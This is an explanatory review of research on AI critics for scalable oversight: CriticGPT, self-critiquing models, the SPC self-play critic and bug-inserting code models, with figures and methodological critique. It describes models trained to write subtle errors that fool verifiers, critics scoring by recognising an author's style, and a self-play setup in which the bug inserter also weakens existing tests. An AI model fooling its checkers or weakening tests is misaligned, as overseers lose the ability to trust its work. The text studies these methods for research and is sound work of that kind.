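Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used planted flaws to test a critic, not to train it. Their model learned by imitating human critiques of model-written summaries. In the test, people listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages up to about 2,900 words long. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model. For some summaries, a person had planted a flaw that was hard to detect and later checked whether readers had found it.

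Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain runs from about 4 to 32. The paper's introduction describes this as finding the flaws 50% more often, but 45% is about two thirds higher than 27%.

Readers with the critiques found fault with 78% of the model's ordinary summaries, against 54% for readers without them. This gain is hard to interpret on its own, because the readers might have been accepting whatever the critic suggested. The summaries with planted flaws made it possible to check. The people who wrote them judged 71% of the aided readers' criticisms valid, against 73% for unaided readers, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

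The readers had no time limit, and their instructions asked them to take long enough to cover nearly every possible criticism. Working alone, they still missed 73% of the planted flaws. They may have missed some because they had also been told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Even so, removing a time limit does not by itself make a carefully hidden error easy to find.

### Bugs that had to get past a critic

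In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used tampered code to train critics. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors then ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

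This filter is loose, and the researchers did not enforce it strictly. A critic that catches a bug 80% of the time would still miss it at least once in three independent attempts about half the time. The filter still made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

That observation is slight evidence that attacks on models also fool people, since the contractors had chosen the bugs for their effect on a model. But it is an impression, and no rate was published. Contractors whose first attempt failed probably also thought harder about what a human reviewer would miss.

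The contractors next compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one built from their own notes. They rated each critique's overall quality and whether it found the planted bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial complaints or invented problems. A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and reinforcement learning trained the critic, CriticGPT, to score highly on that reward model.

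The finished system also searches through 28 possible critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

*reward model's score* + *λ* × *number of passages criticised*

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false complaints.

Training on tampered code seems to have helped, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the ratings caused the gap, because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

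### How the critic compared with human reviewers

The researchers plot catch rates for the inserted bugs and say that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught "substantially more" of them than the human reviewers did. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

These reviewers weren't hurried. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attributed their poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of, for example, particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The reviewers were contractors typical of those who rated ChatGPT's output, not the best reviewers available.

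CriticGPT had an advantage on this test because it had trained on bugs from the same group of contractors. ChatGPT had no such training but still beat the reviewers, even though many contractors had selected bugs because ChatGPT sometimes missed them.

The advantage was smaller on natural errors. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided human ones 62.8% of the time, and critiques written by a person with CriticGPT's help 60.4% of the time. The standard errors are about 2.4 points, so both figures are clearly above 50%, but they measure raters' preferences, not how many errors the critiques caught. The test also used only "natural" errors that a human rater had already noticed, so it left out the errors people miss, for which a critic is most needed.

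McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such answers without a critique, the rating fell that far in only 6% of cases.

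The critic therefore probably found real problems that the first rater had missed, but it didn't make people four times as good at finding them. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and a confidently worded critique may have led some reviewers to mark down a good answer.

False alarms were the critic's main weakness. Its critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human ones did, though fewer than ChatGPT's. People working with the critic produced more false alarms than people working alone, but fewer than the critic alone, because they often deleted its comments. They added comments of their own less often. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also reports that the critic was trained on quite short answers, so its results are little evidence of how it would perform on long programs.

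### The proposal to let a sneaky prover do it

McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between inserted and natural bugs among their method's main limitations, and suggested training models to insert bugs instead. Soon afterwards, Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their sneaky prover might serve as a tampering model for training critics, because it wrote flaws that a hurried person could miss. They did not try this, and their evidence about people came from the flawed pilot.

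A sneaky prover can't quite replace the contractors, because it doesn't provide a note identifying the error. An answer key shows that its final number is wrong, but a critique has to identify which line went wrong. Someone would have to find that line, have the prover report its own flaw and check the report, or use a model that alters one line of a solution known to be correct. More recent projects have mostly used the last method.

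### A critic trained against a sneaky generator

In *SPC* ("self-play critic"), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct step of a maths solution into a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads a problem and a partial solution and judges the latest step.

The generator and the critic both started by imitating examples. The generator learned from pairs of right and wrong steps in PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had labeled each step. For each pair, GPT-4 had picked one of five types of error and described how to turn the right step into the wrong one. The critic learned from about 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

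The game itself needs no human labels. Several models write solutions, and the generator rewrites a randomly chosen step. To check whether the new step does any harm, the model that wrote the original solution continues it several times from each version of the step. The altered step goes to the critic only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

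The generator earns +1 and the critic −1 if the critic accepts a harmful step, and the rewards are reversed if the critic rejects it. The generator also earns −1 for a step that fails the check, so it cannot win by making no real error. When Chen and colleagues left these failed steps out of the generator's training, only 12.1% of its attempts derailed the solution, compared with 21.5% before any play and 33.6% after two rounds with the failed steps included.

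The check measures whether a step makes the model fail, not whether the step is wrong. A correct but confusing step might make the model fail every time, and the critic would then be penalized for accepting it. A wrong step from which the model sometimes recovers would be dropped, even though a person might want it flagged. The strict thresholds reduce mistaken labels but also discard many real errors.

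The generator did get better at fooling the initial critic, succeeding with 20.6% of its harmful steps at first and 30.3% after two rounds. Multiplying these rates by the share of attempts that did harm gives about 4 undetected harmful steps per 100 attempts at first and about 10 per 100 at the end. Most of the rise in the fooling rate seems to have come in the first round, since the paper reports a rate of 32.5% after that round.

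The results also depended on how evenly the generator and critic were matched. When the improved generator played the improved critic, it won only 13.2% of the time, and a critic trained on those games scored 72.0% on ProcessBench, another set of marked solutions, down from 76.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting. They had more success when they played the improved generator against the original critic and then retrained that critic on the data from both rounds. Kirchner and colleagues had similarly restarted their verifier each round and kept the old solutions.

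The tests used equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%. One of them, DeltaBench, contains much longer reasoning than SPC was trained on. The table gives false acceptance rates, calculated from the published scores on wrong steps. The distilled R1 model also has 7 billion parameters and was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Benchmark and measure | SPC before play | After round 1 | After round 2 | Distilled R1 | GPT-4o |
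|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average score | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 75.2% | 70.1% |
| PRM800K, average score | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps accepted | 25.8% | 13.9% | 23.1% | 24.5% | 33.4% |
| PRM800K, right steps rejected | 32.2% | 40.6% | 25.2% | 32.7% | 29.7% |
| DeltaBench, average score | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 49.9% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps accepted | 36.0% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 53.1% | 42.1% |
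| DeltaBench, right steps rejected | 54.1% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 45.1% | 58.0% |

The average scores rose in every round and finished ahead of both comparison models. But the gain did not come mainly from catching more errors, the expected benefit of training against an error-writing model. On PRM800K, the critic's rate of accepting wrong steps fell by only 2.7 points from its level before that training, while its rate of rejecting right steps fell by 7 points. On DeltaBench, its rate of accepting wrong steps rose by 11 points.

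The DeltaBench scores correspond to a rise in sensitivity (*d*′) from about 0.26 to 0.54. The critic became better at telling right steps from wrong ones, but it also became so much more lenient that it caught fewer of the errors. Anyone using it as a safeguard against wrong answers would have to make it stricter again, for instance by lowering its threshold for objecting.

### Other step checkers

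*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the same idea to a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. A generator writes a step and receives +1 if the step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the verifier rejects it, and −1 if it is correct. The verifier is rewarded for accurate verdicts, and training alternates between the two.

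Under this scheme, even a clumsy error always earns a higher reward than a correct step. The role-first reward that Kirchner and colleagues tried had a similar ordering and worked less well than their main reward, but the tasks differ enough that the same may not happen here.

A program decides whether each step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. It checks how similar the wording is, whether the same nouns and numbers appear, and whether the operations come in the same order. This takes little compute and doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. But the program could mark a valid step as wrong because it differs from the reference. If the reference multiplies 3 by 9 and the generator adds 9 three times, the generator might be rewarded for an error it didn't make, and the verifier might learn to score unusual but sound working too low.

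A critic can also raise false alarms on purpose. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a prover solves a problem and then receives a critique, either from a helpful critic that points out the error in a wrong solution or from a misleading critic that makes up an error in a right one. The misleading critic wins if the prover abandons its correct answer, and the prover wins by keeping a correct answer or correcting a wrong one. The game trains the prover to tell real errors from invented ones. A person working with a critic needs the same skill, given how many invented bugs CriticGPT reported.

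### Models that insert bugs into code

Code has an advantage over maths here, because tests can confirm that a bug is real. Several recent projects have trained models to insert bugs, but they used the bugs to train code-repair models rather than critics.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model learns both to insert bugs and to fix them. As the inserter, it explores a codebase, works out how to run the tests, and writes one change that introduces a bug and another that weakens the existing tests. As the solver, it has to fix the bug. Training both roles together with reinforcement learning gave better results than training only the solver on bugs from earlier rounds, presumably because the new bugs stayed matched to the solver's ability.

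In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a model edits a correct program, and the edit counts as a bug if the program still runs but fails at least one test. The same model then tries to repair the program using the test results. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses a separate model for each role, both starting from the same base model. It collects the tasks that the repairing model failed in the previous round and builds new bugs from them, for example by reversing a developer's past fix. The bug inserter is then trained on these bugs so that its new ones target the repairer's weak points.

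A repairer has an easier start than a critic because the code it is given always contains a bug, and failing tests may show where. A critic has to decide whether anything is wrong. This kind of repair training includes no sound code, so it would not penalise a tendency to invent problems in such code. Good results in repair therefore don't guarantee that the same bugs would produce a good critic.

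### Recognising the author without checking the maths

A critic can score well in training by learning to recognise which prover wrote a solution. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions, and 90% of the helpful ones are right and 90% of the sneaky ones are wrong. A critic that recognised the sneaky prover's style could mark everything in that style wrong and everything else right. It would score 90% without checking the arithmetic, but it would be useless on solutions from any other model.

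Kirchner and colleagues raised this problem for their verifiers. With the reward that worked best, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart by the end of the first round but not in the last. With the role-first reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout, which fits the researchers' suspicion that differences in style kept that verifier from learning to check the maths.

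So the objection is strong for early solutions and much weaker for late ones from the better run. Some of it remains, since a larger critic might detect a style that a tiny classifier missed.

The simplest remedy is to keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each role. If 10 of 100 sneaky solutions were right, a developer could keep those 10 and 10 of the wrong ones. With the helpful solutions balanced in the same way, a critic that judged solutions only by recognising their author would score 50%. The drawback is that the developer would discard 80 of the 100 sneaky solutions.

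The two-model game in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by design weakens the shortcut of judging a solution by which model wrote it. Its honest translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. If half the solutions are honest, 57% of those are right, as on the test problems, and every sneaky one is wrong, then marking all honest solutions right and all sneaky ones wrong would be 78.5% accurate. Marking everything wrong would be 71.5% accurate, so knowing the author adds only 7 points.

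SPC has the opposite problem. During play, the critic sees right steps from the models that wrote the solutions and wrong steps from the sneaky generator, so it could always tell whether a step was right by recognizing which model wrote it. The benchmark results are some evidence that the critic learned more than this, because the sneaky generator wrote none of the benchmarks' errors, and a critic that had learned only the generator's style would not have improved on them.

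The critic may still rely partly on style. That would make it too trusting of errors written in any other style, as it was on DeltaBench. But after the first round on PRM800K, the critic became much stricter, so style alone does not explain the results. Having the generator also rewrite correct steps, without changing their meaning, could settle the question, because the same model would then have written both the correct and incorrect steps.

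McAleese and colleagues had a better safeguard. Their contractors changed only part of each program and rated whether the critique described the particular bug, so merely detecting that a program had been tampered with would not earn a critic a good rating. The researchers also trained classifiers to detect tampering and found that small ones struggled, so the inserted bugs left no obvious trace. SPC's critic also writes an analysis, but its reward during play depends only on whether its verdict is right, so it can be rewarded even when the analysis is wrong.

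### Planted errors that differ from natural ones

A critic trained on planted errors may learn to look only for the kinds of error that people or models tend to plant. McAleese and colleagues saw this in their critic without the extra search. It did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned not to report types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average, and harder for people to catch.

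A test on planted errors can overstate how much a critic has improved. Suppose, for example, that natural errors are 60% arithmetic slips and 40% misreadings of the question, while planted errors are 95% arithmetic slips and 5% misreadings. A critic at first catches half of each kind. After training, it catches 80% of the slips and 30% of the misreadings. Its catch rate rises from 50% to 77.5% on planted errors but only to 60% on natural errors, and a reviewer would get less help with misreadings than before.

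The errors a model plants on purpose don't automatically resemble the ones it makes by accident, even though the same model writes both. Rewarding the model for fooling a judge or breaking a test pulls its errors away from what it would ordinarily write. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, bugs became less realistic when rewards were based only on tests. Asking for bugs without further guidance has a different problem. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, it produced superficial one-line changes.

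The second of these projects responded by tying the generated bugs to collections of reference bugs. *SWE-growth* instead evaluates its training by repair of real reported issues. McAleese and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did the equivalent for critics by testing them on errors that nobody planted. Their results suggest that planted errors are useful for training even though they are unrepresentative. OpenAI's critic caught more natural bugs and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT with comparable training, and SPC's average scores rose on solutions with natural errors.

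Matching planted errors exactly to natural ones would be a mistake, though, if the concern is a model that has learned to exploit its checker, because such training produces errors that are not typical of ordinary mistakes. A sneaky prover's solutions may be better practice for catching those errors, but a worse guide to everyday slips.

### Errors that fool a model but not a person

Using a sneaky prover has two possible benefits, and only one of them depends on whether its attacks also fool people. The other is a verifier or critic that is harder to fool when it works alone. The later verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained took longer to fool, regardless of how people judged the same solutions.

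SPC also improved other models' work with no person involved. It checked each step as a model wrote it, and the model rewrote rejected steps up to five times. On 500 competition-style problems, this raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 78.0% to 83.0%. On a harder exam, the score rose from 16.7% with a majority vote among five solutions to 23.3%, but the exam has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of two problems. Used without voting, the critic did not improve the distilled R1 model's score on that exam (52.6%, against 53.8% with no critic).

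To help people, a critic has to catch errors that they miss. Suppose people reviewing 100 wrong solutions catch 80, and a critic catches 60. The combined total depends on which 60 the critic catches. If its catches are independent of people's, it will find about 12 of the 20 that people missed, bringing the total to about 92. If it catches only blatant errors that people notice anyway, the total stays at 80. If its 60 include all 20 that people missed, the total is 100.

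Errors chosen to fool a small verifier could lead to any of these outcomes. The errors from early rounds were mostly crude, and people in the pilot caught a fairly large share of them, so a critic trained on them would mostly learn to find errors that people can already find. The later solutions, which have one small flaw in otherwise correct working, look more useful. It would be more direct to show sneaky solutions to people for a short time and train the critic on the ones they accept. That would take human labour, but much less than writing every error by hand, and the training data would no longer depend on the assumption that errors that fool the verifier also fool people.

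### Do people catch more with a critic?

Experiments by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues show that a critic can help people find more faults, but in both cases people had planted the errors used to train or test it. Chen and colleagues' main experiments measure how well SPC grades steps and guides other models, not whether it helps people.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a stricter experiment, in which people had to reach a verdict that could be checked. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, with one solution in each pair that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct and could not run the code. The critic's comments did not significantly improve their accuracy.

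The researchers suspect that the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage. They sampled the model many times to find a correct solution to each problem, but gave the critic only one attempt and used an early version of it without the extra search. A stronger critic might well do better. Still, of the tests described here, this one is closest to a reviewer's real decision, and it suggests that finding more faults does not always lead to better verdicts.

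False alarms may be part of the reason. On PRM800K, the final version of SPC rejected 25.2% of correct steps. If its errors were independent from step to step, about 95% of fully correct ten-step solutions would receive at least one false objection. When the critic guides another model, a false objection adds a little computation. But a person has to look into each objection, and may start to ignore them all if most turn out to be wrong.

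Critiques also take time to read. The model-written critiques in McAleese and colleagues' training data averaged between about 225 and 310 tokens, or roughly 170 to 230 words. Reading that many words takes 40 to 55 seconds at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer with the 45 seconds allowed in the maths experiment might run out of time before looking at the solution. A critic for such reviewers would have to do less, perhaps only mark the line most likely to be wrong, and it would have to pick that line accurately.
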